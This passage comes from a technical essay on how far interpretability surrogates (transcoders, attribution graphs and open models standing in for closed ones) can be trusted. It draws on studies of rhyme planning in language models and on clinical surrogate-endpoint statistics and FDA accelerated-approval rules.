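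They usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes false confirmation more likely. If a worthless feature had a 5% chance of passing the test with any one range, and the results were independent, it would have a 58% chance of passing with at least one of 17 ranges. Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the range on one set of prompts and testing on another. They can also predict how the effect should vary with the range. In the acronym task, the "Analytics" features act through other features in layers 13 and beyond, so their effect should weaken once the range covers those layers and holds them fixed.

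Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. With attention frozen, A affects B through the same fixed weights that researchers multiplied to draw the edge. Suppressing A will therefore reduce B almost regardless of how the rest of the network works, and is certain to do so if the intervention's range of layers ends at B's layer. Only the effects on C and the answer test the claim. Researchers should also repeat the test with attention free to change.

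### Control features and random directions

The controls for an intervention repeat the same edit with random features from the same layer and with random directions of the same length. Jacopin (2026) used both controls in *Planning or Improvisation?* when testing whether small open models plan rhymes. He amplified a feature that promotes a chosen rhyme word at each position of an unfinished poem in turn, and measured the probability that the model would produce that word next. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability reached 0.48, but only when he amplified the feature at the last token before the rhyme.

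In all ten draws, the random feature also had its largest effect at that token's position, measured by the probability of the token it promoted. The position therefore shows where a change has the most direct route to the output, and is weak evidence of where the model chooses its rhyme. The size of the effect was specific to the rhyme feature, since no random feature raised the probability of its promoted token above four in a million.

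In one Qwen-3 model, the rhyme feature raised the probability of its word 33,860-fold, but only to 0.009. The best random feature raised the probability of its own token to 0.002, and Jacopin did not count the rhyme result as a feature-specific effect. Researchers should report the probabilities before and after the change as well as the ratio, because a ratio can be enormous when the starting probability is tiny.

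### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on each later feature's activation with the influence the graph had assigned to that pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs can often be used to predict which of two effects will be larger. But the comparison ignored the sign of each effect, and a ranking does not show whether the predicted sizes are right. Part of the correlation probably comes from direct connections, where this kind of test makes agreement almost certain.

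The correlation covers only features, not the model's answer. In a related test, the graph's influence scores also predicted how much removing a feature would change the output, and predicted this better than the feature's activation or its direct edges alone.

A harder test compares everything that changes. They disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer on, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted change is $r$ times as long as the true one and the cosine similarity is $c$, this error is

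$$1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.4, so the results are what one would expect from predictions that are about the right size but point about 37 degrees away from the true direction. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

The discrepancies grew over later layers. Larger dictionaries (transcoders with more features) did slightly worse on direction and much worse on magnitude. A prediction with the same cosine of 0.8 but three times the true length would have an error of 5.2, far worse than predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalisation is the cause. The original network rescales its activations when a disturbance makes them larger, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old value.

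These larger dictionaries had better reconstructions, so a researcher who picks a transcoder for its low reconstruction error may pick one that predicts interventions less well. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well. Their error was smaller one layer after the change, but in the largest ones it then grew slightly faster. For any of these surrogates, a claim about how much an edit will change an answer many layers later should be based on measurements of the original network.

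### Why a successful test proves less than it seems to

Most of the case studies by Ameisen and colleagues still passed their tests, partly because the tests were coarse. The tests usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the best range of layers. A case study could therefore pass even if its graph contained quite large errors.

Strong interventions can also put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. In Jacopin's experiments, the features he was supposedly suppressing were already inactive at the position where the method worked, so setting them to negative values only added a new push in the opposite direction. The test showed the effect such a push can have, but it didn't establish the features' role when the model writes a poem.

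Removing a feature that matters can seem to have no effect, because other components may compensate for the edit. This tempts researchers to strengthen the intervention until they see an effect, so they should report the results at every strength they tried, starting with simple removal.

The most serious difficulty is that several mechanisms can predict the same result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model that already represents "accountant" as the upcoming noun can use it to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always chose "a". Removing features for the planned noun made "an" less likely where the model had succeeded, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely where the model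 had failed. Amplifying the same number of random features did not help.

But the "accountant" feature might simply promote the token "an" directly. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects were much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped. This is good evidence that the noun features work partly through other features, such as those that promote "an". It also rules out the explanation that the effects are entirely direct, which the test with random features could not do.

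### Do language models plan their rhymes?

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model often wrote a different line, such as one ending in "a powerful habit". They also suppressed both words and injected "green" at each position in turn, but only the intervention at the newline changed the ending. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

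*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines two testable conditions for planning. **Forward planning** requires an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. **Backward planning** requires the same representation to shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word or concept. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". That could be forward planning, but it isn't backward planning, because the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

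The researchers then had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and inserted features for another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The largest model ordinarily rhymed about 60% of the time, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and had the steered model supply it again. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the line it had written while steered, so it had evidently done little to prepare the steered line for its new ending.

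Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without using a transcoder, they averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. This usually redirected the rhyme and also changed the words leading up to it. To test for backward planning, they took second lines generated without steering, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the rest. Every model restored the expected rhyme more often than chance.

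This is a looser test than comparing steered and original lines. One of their first lines ends with "a bird's wing", and a second line about birds may well end in "sing" because of its subject, even if the model did not plan the rhyme. Their steering also worked at the last word of the first line. A change there may only alter the word the model looks back at when choosing a rhyme, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that Qwen-3 models look back this way near the end of the second line.

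In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the last word and the newline separately by running a model on two poems with different rhymes and copying its internal state at one position from one run to the other. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the newline's state at layer 33 switched the rhyme 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of poems, the confidence interval ran from 48% to 78%. By around layer 30, most of the last word's influence on the rhyme had shifted to the newline. Five attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) carried most of the rhyme information to the newline.

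In every other model tested, including Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the newline's state had almost no effect, while copying the last word's state worked well. Yet probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline's state in these large models too. The probe results alone would have suggested that all of them plan the rhyme at the newline.

### The stress test

Jacopin's September 2026 stress test covers seven combinations of four open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and their cross-layer transcoders. He split the original finding into three separate claims: an intervention works at only one position, this position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there.

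The claim about a single position held in all seven combinations, but the position was the last token before the rhyme or, in one combination, the token before that. Only two combinations produced effects large enough to change the text. The newline had no effect on the rhyme, and features that promote rhyming words were no more common at the newline than in the middle of a line.

These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also stopped them at the newline and let the model write the whole last line. When he amplified the feature for "around" at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with "around". A typical one was "Around the town, she went about." The number of lines ending in the target rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but some of these only repeated the injected word. Among lines without "around" before the final word, the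 count fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin devised this recount after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, but it shows how an intervention can raise its own measure of success by making the model repeat the injected word.

He had no attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he found his features by searching for those that promote rhyming words. That search could have missed features that represent a plan in some other form, so he also copied the newline's entire state, at every layer, between poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. In Gemma 2 2B, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could be chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

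The studies used different interventions, so their results are not directly comparable, but together they show how much the answer depends on the model and on the test:

| Study | Model | Where a change altered the rhyme | Did the line prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Mainly the last word of the first line | Yes, more than chance |
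| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3 8B and 14B | End of the first line | Little sign of it |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Last word, then newline in later layers | Not tested |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen-3 32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Last word of the first line | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Just before the rhyme | Not tested |

### When a prediction fails

Before drawing conclusions from a failed test, researchers should check that it could have succeeded. Jacopin copied states at a position where the two poems' activations were identical, which should have changed nothing. An early version of his code failed this check, which revealed a bug. His earlier work had also reported active rhyme features just before the rhyme, because the code read activations from the wrong place in the layer. The features' activations were exactly zero when read from the right place. In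 the newline experiment, by contrast, the injected word nearly always appeared at the start of the line, so the edit had clearly taken effect.

Showing that the surrogate is at fault takes evidence that does not depend on it. If copying the whole state changes the rhyme but editing the features does not, either the transcoder missed the relevant features or the researchers chose the wrong ones. Trying other features and another transcoder can help show which. For one target word in one Qwen-3 model, the feature that best matched the word raised its probability 33,860-fold with one transcoder and about fivefold with another. A different feature from the more successful transcoder raised it only 3.5-fold, so the choice of feature and the choice of transcoder both mattered. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the whole state at the newline also failed, so a poor transcoder can't explain the result there.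 Jacopin did not run that test on the other three models, so the transcoder could still be at fault for them.

If the claim holds in some networks and fails in others under the same test, researchers should narrow it. The narrower claim has to predict something new, because otherwise they could rescue any claim by excluding the networks where it failed. Jacopin's results suggest that small models don't plan at the newline but larger ones might. Ma and Rui's results show that size is not enough, because the claim fails in Llama-3.1-70B but holds in the much smaller Gemma-3-27B. A better candidate is that a model uses the newline only if some of its attention heads carry the rhyme there and later layers read it. Researchers could test this by looking for such heads in models nobody has examined, predicting which models will respond to copying the newline's state, and only then copying it.

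Researchers should discard a claim for a given network when a test that does not rely on the surrogate could have detected the effect but did not. By that standard, Gemma 2 2B does not store its rhyme plan at the newline on the kind of poem tested, and the general claim that language models plan their rhymes there is false. The original claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku still stands, but the model is closed, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot check it by copying the newline state from one poem to another.

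## Estimating how well effects in the surrogate predict effects in the original

A successful intervention on the original network supports one claim about one kind of prompt. Researchers who use a replacement model for many claims also need to know how accurate its predictions usually are, including for interventions that nobody has tried on the original. Doctors face a similar problem when a new drug has improved a surrogate endpoint but the survival data are years away. They check how closely effects on the surrogate matched effects on survival in past trials that measured both.

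### Two levels of association

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues published the standard method in 2000. It uses patient data from many trials and works in two stages. The first stage estimates two treatment effects in each trial. For patient $j$ in trial $i$,

$$S_{ij} = \mu_i + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \nu_i + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \eta_{ij}.$$

As before, $Z$ is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control. The drug's effect in trial $i$ is $\alpha_i$ on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ on the true endpoint. $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ measure how far a patient is above or below the average for their treatment group. Their squared correlation is the individual-level association, which is high if patients who do better than their group's average on the surrogate also do better on the true endpoint.

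The second stage treats each trial as one data point and fits a line through the pairs of effects:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + u_i, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\text{Var}(\beta)}.$$

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in true effects that the line explains. It measures the association that matters for predicting the next trial. The method's inventors first fitted everything in a single model, but *Informed decision‐making* reports that this took too much computation and that the two-stage version became the preferred alternative.

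It is hard to base a decision on an R². Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, repeat two objections by Gail and colleagues. The first is that nobody knows what value below 1 is good enough. The second is that unless R² is exactly 1, a prediction from the surrogate keeps some uncertainty however large the new trial is, whereas a large enough trial can measure the outcome directly to any desired precision.

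Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero true effect. To find it, researchers draw a prediction interval around the regression line and locate the point where the interval first excludes zero. The threshold is in the surrogate's units, such as millimetres of mercury for blood pressure. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* found the threshold less sensitive to measurement error than R².

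### One blood-cancer test, two results

Minimal residual disease is the small number of cancer cells left after treatment. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow, sensitive tests can find one cancer cell among 100,000 cells. Patients with no detectable cancer cells usually stay well for longer, so drug companies wanted to use the test as a surrogate for progression-free survival, which can take many years to measure.

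*EVIDENCE meta-analysis* (Landgren, Prior and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight trials with 4,907 newly diagnosed myeloma patients. The individual-level odds ratio was 4.02, meaning that patients with no detectable disease had about four times the odds of remaining free of progression. The trial-level R² was 0.67 or 0.84, depending on the statistical model. *Minimal Residual Disease-Based End Point for Accelerated Assessment of Clinical Trials* (Shi, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial-level R² of 0.61 to 0.70 from 11 trials. In April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to accept the test for minimal residual disease for accelerated approval in myeloma. The FDA later issued draft guidance, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026).

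The test did much worse in childhood leukaemia. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* (Galimberti, Devidas and colleagues, 2018) covers 4,830 children in two large trials comparing the steroids dexamethasone and prednisone. The individual-level odds ratio was 3.90, almost the same as in myeloma, but the trial-level R² was 0.09 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.29), far below the required 0.80.

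The method needs at least ten trials, so they divided the two trials into 28 regional groups of hospitals. Every group compared the same two steroids, and the true effects may have differed little from one region to the next. That alone would lower R². But the results for the main treatment groups also show the surrogate giving poor predictions. Each figure compares dexamethasone with prednisone, and a value below 1 favours dexamethasone:

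| Group | Odds of more residual disease | Rate of relapse or other failure |
|---|---|---|
| European trial | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Second trial, high-dose methotrexate | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Second trial, other methotrexate schedule | 1.39 | 0.95 |

In the middle row, dexamethasone left residual disease unchanged but prevented about a third of the failures. In the bottom row, it increased residual disease without a clear effect on failures.

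### Why the two levels can disagree

Some children have leukaemia that resists treatment. Whichever steroid they take, they have more residual disease after a month and relapse more often, so residual disease and relapse are strongly associated among children on the same treatment. We can't infer from this association how changing the steroid would affect relapse, since a steroid may affect relapse in ways that a marrow cell count after one month doesn't capture.

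Schultzberg proves that neither level of evidence implies the other. His proof uses trials like these four:

| Drug | Effect on $S$ | Change in $T$ per unit of $S$ | Effect on $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each trial, the whole effect passes through $S$ and all of Prentice's criteria hold, but R² across the trials is zero because a drug that raises $S$ by 2 is as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1. Conversely, if every drug changes $S$ and $T$ by the same amount, but patients' other variation on the two measures is unrelated, the individual-level association is zero and the trial-level R² is 1.

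For a replacement model, prompts take the place of patients. The original and the replacement are both more confident on easy prompts than on hard ones, so their probabilities will be strongly correlated across prompts even if the replacement can't predict the effect of suppressing a feature.

### A worked example with ten families

For a replacement model, a family of related prompts with one kind of intervention corresponds to a trial. For each family, researchers measure the average effect in both the replacement model and the original.

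The numbers below are invented. In each family, imaginary researchers suppressed the features that were the main cause of the answer in the attribution graph. They recorded the average fall in that answer's probability, in percentage points, over 1,000 prompts. The predicted fall comes from the local replacement model.

| Family (invented data) | Fall in replacement model, $x$ | Fall in original, $y$ |
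|---|---|---|
| Rhyming couplets | 10 | 9 |
| Software licences | 15 | 5 |
| Verb agreement | 20 | 20 |
| Acronyms | 25 | 13 |
| Opposites | 30 | 29 |
| Two-digit addition | 30 | 16 |
| Multiple choice | 35 | 22 |
| Countries of cities | 40 | 37 |
| Medical diagnoses | 45 | 28 |
| State capitals | 50 | 41 |

The averages are $\bar{x} = 30$ and $\bar{y} = 22$. The sums needed for the regression are

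$$S_{xx} = \sum (x-\bar{x})^2 = 1500, \quad S_{yy} = \sum (y-\bar{y})^2 = 1250, \quad S_{xy} = \sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y}) = 1200.$$

The slope is $1200/1500 = 0.8$ and the intercept is $22 - 0.8 \times 30 = -2$, so the line is

$$\hat{y} = -2 + 0.8x, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1200^2}{1500 \times 1250} \approx 0.77.$$

The replacement model overestimates effects in the original, whose probability falls by only 0.8 points for every extra point of decrease the replacement predicts. An R² of 0.77 would count as "very good" on the scale in *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, but it is below the 0.80 that Galimberti's team required.

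The prediction interval gives a better idea of how useful the line is. The squared distances of the points from the line add up to 290, so the typical distance is $s = \sqrt{290/8} \approx 6.0$ points. For a new family with predicted fall $x_0$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat{y} \pm 2.31\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{(x_0 - 30)^2}{1500}},$$

where 2.31 is the value of the t distribution for eight degrees of freedom. If the replacement model predicts a fall of 35 points, the best estimate for the original is 26, with an interval from about 11 to 41. A predicted fall of 20 points gives an estimate of 14 and an interval from −1 to 29, so the original's probability might not fall at all.

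The lower limit reaches zero at $x_0 \approx 21$, which is the surrogate threshold effect. If the replacement model predicts a smaller fall, we can't use it to establish even the direction of the change in the original. A developer who needs a real fall of at least 10 points can require the lower limit to reach 10 instead of zero, which raises the threshold to about 33.

Researchers can check the line by leaving out one family at a time and predicting it from the other nine. Here the worst prediction is off by about 8 points, and every family falls within its interval. But all ten families use the same type of intervention on the same network, so the line does not apply to amplifying features or to another network's transcoders.

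The example also illustrates Gail's second objection. Even with thousands of families, the interval at 35 would shrink only from about ±15 points to about ±12, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between families. Running the original network on 1,000 prompts from the new family would measure the effect to within a few points. The regression is worth using when that direct test is impractical, such as when researchers want to screen a million features for the few hundred worth testing.

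### How many families, and how varied

Ten families are too few to estimate R² precisely. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 above runs from 0.30 to 0.94. Clinical estimates are also imprecise. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, reconstructed patient data from the published survival curves of 11 myeloma trials and obtained an R² of 0.69, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.89. By May 2026, *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma* had 20 comparisons and an interval from 0.52 to 0.89.

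Ge and colleagues also simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials in which they knew the true association, then applied the criteria that one research group had used when presenting the myeloma data to the FDA's advisers. A surrogate counted as fully validated only if its R² was above 0.8 on at least one of two estimates and it met further conditions on the other estimate, the confidence limits and the individual-level odds ratio. When the true R² was 0.65, the criteria wrongly validated about a quarter of the simulated surrogates. When it was 0.95 and the true odds ratio was also high enough to justify validation, they wrongly rejected between a quarter and a third.

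Almost every simulated surrogate met the criteria for "reasonably likely", the level needed for accelerated approval, including 98.8% of those with a true R² of 0.3 and no individual-level association. A surrogate could qualify on its individual-level odds ratio alone if the ratio was clearly above 1 and its estimate was above 3. The method greatly overestimated this ratio, perhaps because patients who survive longer have more time to respond. Residual disease in childhood leukaemia would also qualify under the odds ratio rule, despite its R² of 0.09.

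The range of effects matters as much as the number of data points. The 11 myeloma trials had similar effects, so they gave little information about the slope. In the invented example, keeping only the four families with predicted falls between 25 and 35 points reduces R² from 0.77 to 0.27, although the slope hardly changes. Researchers should therefore include interventions with small predicted effects as well as large ones.

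But variety can mislead if it comes from mixing different classes of intervention. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes, each with an R² of zero. Both effects are low on average in one class and high in the other, so pooling the classes gives an R² of 0.81. The same would happen if researchers pooled interventions on random features, which do almost nothing in either model, with interventions that destroy the answer in both. The regression line would connect the two clusters but could not predict which of two important features matters more. Schultzberg recommends defining the classes before looking at the data and never pooling across them.

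### Errors in the measured effects

The regression treats each measured effect as exact. Random error in either effect weakens the apparent relationship, and if the errors in the two are independent,

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \kappa_S\, \kappa_T\, R^2_{\text{true}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects} + \text{variance of errors}}.$$

With 1,000 prompts per family, the error in the invented example would be about one point and would barely affect R². With a few dozen prompts, the error might be 6 points, and R² would be about 0.50 instead of 0.77. Subtracting the error variance before calculating R² corrects for this. Using more prompts also reduces the error, and adding prompts is far easier than adding patients.

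Running both models on the same prompts creates a different problem, because shared errors make the surrogate look better than it is. If the sample happens to contain unusually fragile prompts, for example, the measured effect will be too large in both models. In simulations by Schultzberg with a true R² of 0.60, the corrected estimate rose to 0.86 when the two errors had a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.98 when it was 0.5. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a separate sample of prompts for each model from the same family, or by using so many prompts that the errors are negligible.

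A biased choice of families does more damage than either kind of error. Companies often test a change on users only if it has already passed some informal check, so their records leave out the failures. In one of his examples, the correction then subtracts more error than the remaining data contain, and an R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1, even though the narrower range of effects might be expected to make the relationship look weaker. Anyone who built a regression from published attribution graphs would have a similar problem, since researchers mostly publish graphs whose interventions worked.

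### Interventions unlike those pooled

A regression line fitted to past interventions applies to a new one only if the new one resembles them, and this condition can be narrow. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025) found a clear slope of −0.35 relating treatment effects on residual disease to effects on progression in patients with newly diagnosed myeloma. In patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment, the slope was −0.06, not clearly different from zero. The FDA's draft guidance notes that the pooled trials included no CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells, and that it is unknown whether the results apply to them.

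Suppose researchers add an eleventh family to the invented example, this time suppressing the features behind a refusal to give dangerous advice. The replacement model predicts that the probability of refusing will fall by 40 points, and the line gives an interval of 15 to 45 points for the fall in the original. But the probability in the original might barely fall, because another pathway takes over. Researchers could not have learned this from any statistic on the first ten families, because none of them involved refusals.

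Hierarchical models, such as those in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, let the relationship between surrogate and original effects differ between classes of treatment while using what the classes have in common. They help when a new class has a few results of its own. If it has none, the only safe option is to test some of its interventions on the original network.

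### Deciding from test scores alone

In October 2026, Schultzberg turned this method into a rule for AI companies. A company that has tested a change offline then releases it, drops it, or tries it on users in a randomised experiment. Past changes that went through both kinds of test provide the pairs of effects. If $m(x)$ is the predicted effect on users for a test improvement of $x$, and $\sqrt{v}$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, the company accepts a 10% risk of a useless or harmful release and goes ahead only if

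$$m(x) \ge 1.28\,\sqrt{v}.$$

This is the surrogate threshold effect again, with a one-sided limit. His running example is an imaginary customer-support agent whose test has an R² of 0.6 after correction. The agent's developers could release any change that improved the score by at least 2.94 points and drop any that lowered it by 3.02 or more. Even with a surrogate this good, the other 80% of changes would still need an experiment.

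He checked the rule in simulations. With 100 past changes to learn from and a target risk of 5%, harmful or useless releases averaged 3.3%, but the rate was above 5% in a fifth of the simulated companies. The rule failed badly when one change in five followed a different, hidden relationship. It estimated the overall R² almost correctly, but 26% of its releases were mistakes, against a target of 10%.

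For real data, he used the archive of Upworthy, a news site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, he had 183 pairs of headlines. Both effects were measured precisely, yet the corrected R² was only 0.023. The threshold was 134 points on a scale that ends at 100, so the rule released nothing.

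The weak relationship is unsurprising, because a clear headline doesn't necessarily attract clicks. The result shows that the rule can be used to reject a bad surrogate, but so far the evidence that it leads to good decisions with a good surrogate comes only from simulations.

Two of his warnings apply to replacement models. One concerns tests graded by a language model. If the grader is equally accurate before and after a change, its mistakes only shrink the measured effect. But if it recognises good answers three percentage points less often after the change, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding test questions makes that estimate more precise without correcting it. Suppressing a feature often makes a network's writing clumsier, and a grader that judges whether answers are harmful might react to the change in style. People should therefore label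 samples of answers produced with the intervention and without it.

The other warning is that once a company trusts the rule, it releases changes with high scores without an experiment and so stops collecting data on the decisions that carry the risk. He simulated a product whose developers begin to find changes that raise the score without helping users. Mistaken releases rose to 31%, and monitoring the remaining experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also ran experiments on a random 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs. He recommends such audits for any rule of this kind. Researchers who stop testing a replacement model's confident predictions lose the same kind of information, and for them an audit takes only some computing time.

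### Open models standing in for closed ones

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't build a replacement model for its network, because they can't see inside it. Many study an open model instead and hope the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

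Some closed models reveal the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. For a yes-or-no question, that is enough to calculate

$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

which measures how strongly the model leans towards yes. The researchers used 3,270 questions about short passages. They removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded the change in $\ell$, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. Then they compared every pair of models on both measures.

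The median squared correlation between the surrogate and the original was 0.72 for their answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. For the effects of removing single words, it fell to 0.17. Chance can't explain the gap, because repeated measurements of the same effects agreed at 0.91 or better. Across all tests, agreement was higher for answers than for effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

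Much of the agreement on answers came from mixing two groups of questions, as in the example with two clusters. Models lean towards yes when the right answer is yes and towards no when it is no, which produces a high correlation even if they agree on little else. Among questions whose answer is yes, the correlation was 0.50 for how strongly the models leaned and 0.43 for the effects. Among questions whose answer is no, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.43. Among questions that both models got right, they were about 0.2 and more than 0.5.

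The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* calls agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying over an explanation from one model to the other. The reversal suggests that close agreement on confidence isn't necessary, at least where both models give the right answer. The warning that agreement is insufficient still holds in practice, since a high correlation between the models' answers was a poor guide to whether they used the same evidence.

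Access to the open models' internals helped less than one might expect, because two models can look alike on internal measures and still respond differently to an intervention. The models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but attention in one model predicted almost none of the effects that removing sentences had on another (0.002). Removing a sentence also changed the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.84), but the models were much less similar in how far that change pointed towards yes or no (0.20).

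The open model is also more useful on some prompts than the average suggests. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, its guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its guesses were accurate. A researcher could therefore restrict claims about the closed model to prompts where one sentence strongly supports the open model's answer, after checking the accuracy on a sample.

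These experiments compare effects, so they are closer to trial-level evidence than a comparison of answers is. But each effect comes from one prompt, and nobody has averaged the effects over families or calculated a threshold. The experiments also cover only changes to the input, and only questions with a fixed set of answers. Chlenski and colleagues caution that removing sentences may not be a suitable test for claims about internal circuits.

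When an attribution graph of an open model is used to explain a closed model, the explanation depends on two surrogates. The transcoder has to predict the effects of interventions in the open model, and the open model has to predict the effects of interventions in the closed model. If each step had an R² of 0.7 and their errors were unrelated, the R² for the whole chain would be $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

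## Deciding how far regulators and developers may rely on the surrogate

How far to rely on a surrogate depends on the decision at hand as well as on how well the surrogate predicts effects in the original. A surrogate may be good enough for choosing the next experiment but not for justifying a product's release. Drug regulators have had to make this judgment many times. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 accelerated approvals through June 2025.

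### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), draft guidance for drug companies, grades surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them. A surrogate known to predict clinical benefit, such as blood pressure, counts as validated and can support regular approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval. For example, the agency has accepted a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1 gram per decilitre after 24 weeks as reasonably likely to mean that people with sickle cell disease will feel or function better. Many other measures have too little evidence for either kind of approval.

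Accelerated approval doesn't lower the legal standard for showing that a drug affects the surrogate endpoint. The FDA accepts more doubt only about whether that effect will help patients. The agency judges this from the biology of the disease and from data. The best support is a trial-level association between the surrogate and the outcome in past trials. Without such trials, as with many rare diseases, the agency weighs animal studies, population studies and knowledge of how the disease works. It warns that a correlation with the outcome is not enough, and cites the failures of drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats or raised HDL cholesterol.

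The agency accepts a surrogate for a context of use, meaning a stated purpose, population and set of conditions. Evidence from one class of drugs counts for more if the new drug belongs to that class. The effect may also have to reach a minimum size.

A surrogate can also move up a grade. The FDA once treated a 24-week reduction in viral load as reasonably likely to predict benefit from an HIV drug, and required a 48-week reduction to confirm that benefit. Viral load is now a validated surrogate, so a shorter reduction can support regular approval.

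### The confirmatory trial and the 2022 reform

The FDA created accelerated approval by regulation in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. It is for drugs that treat serious diseases for which existing treatments don't work well enough. The company must run a confirmatory trial and describe the remaining uncertainty about the drug's benefit on the drug's label. The FDA says companies should not use this route if an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

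For thirty years the agency had limited means to make companies finish these trials. In late 2022 Congress gave it the power to require that a trial be under way before approval, and to set enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must now report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

According to FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), also a draft, a trial generally counts as under way if it has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and has progressed enough to suggest that the company will meet that date. The timing matters because few patients will accept a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. If the agency expects this problem to be especially bad, it may require the company to finish enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some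 very rare diseases, or when the trial depends on a future event such as an outbreak.

### How withdrawal works

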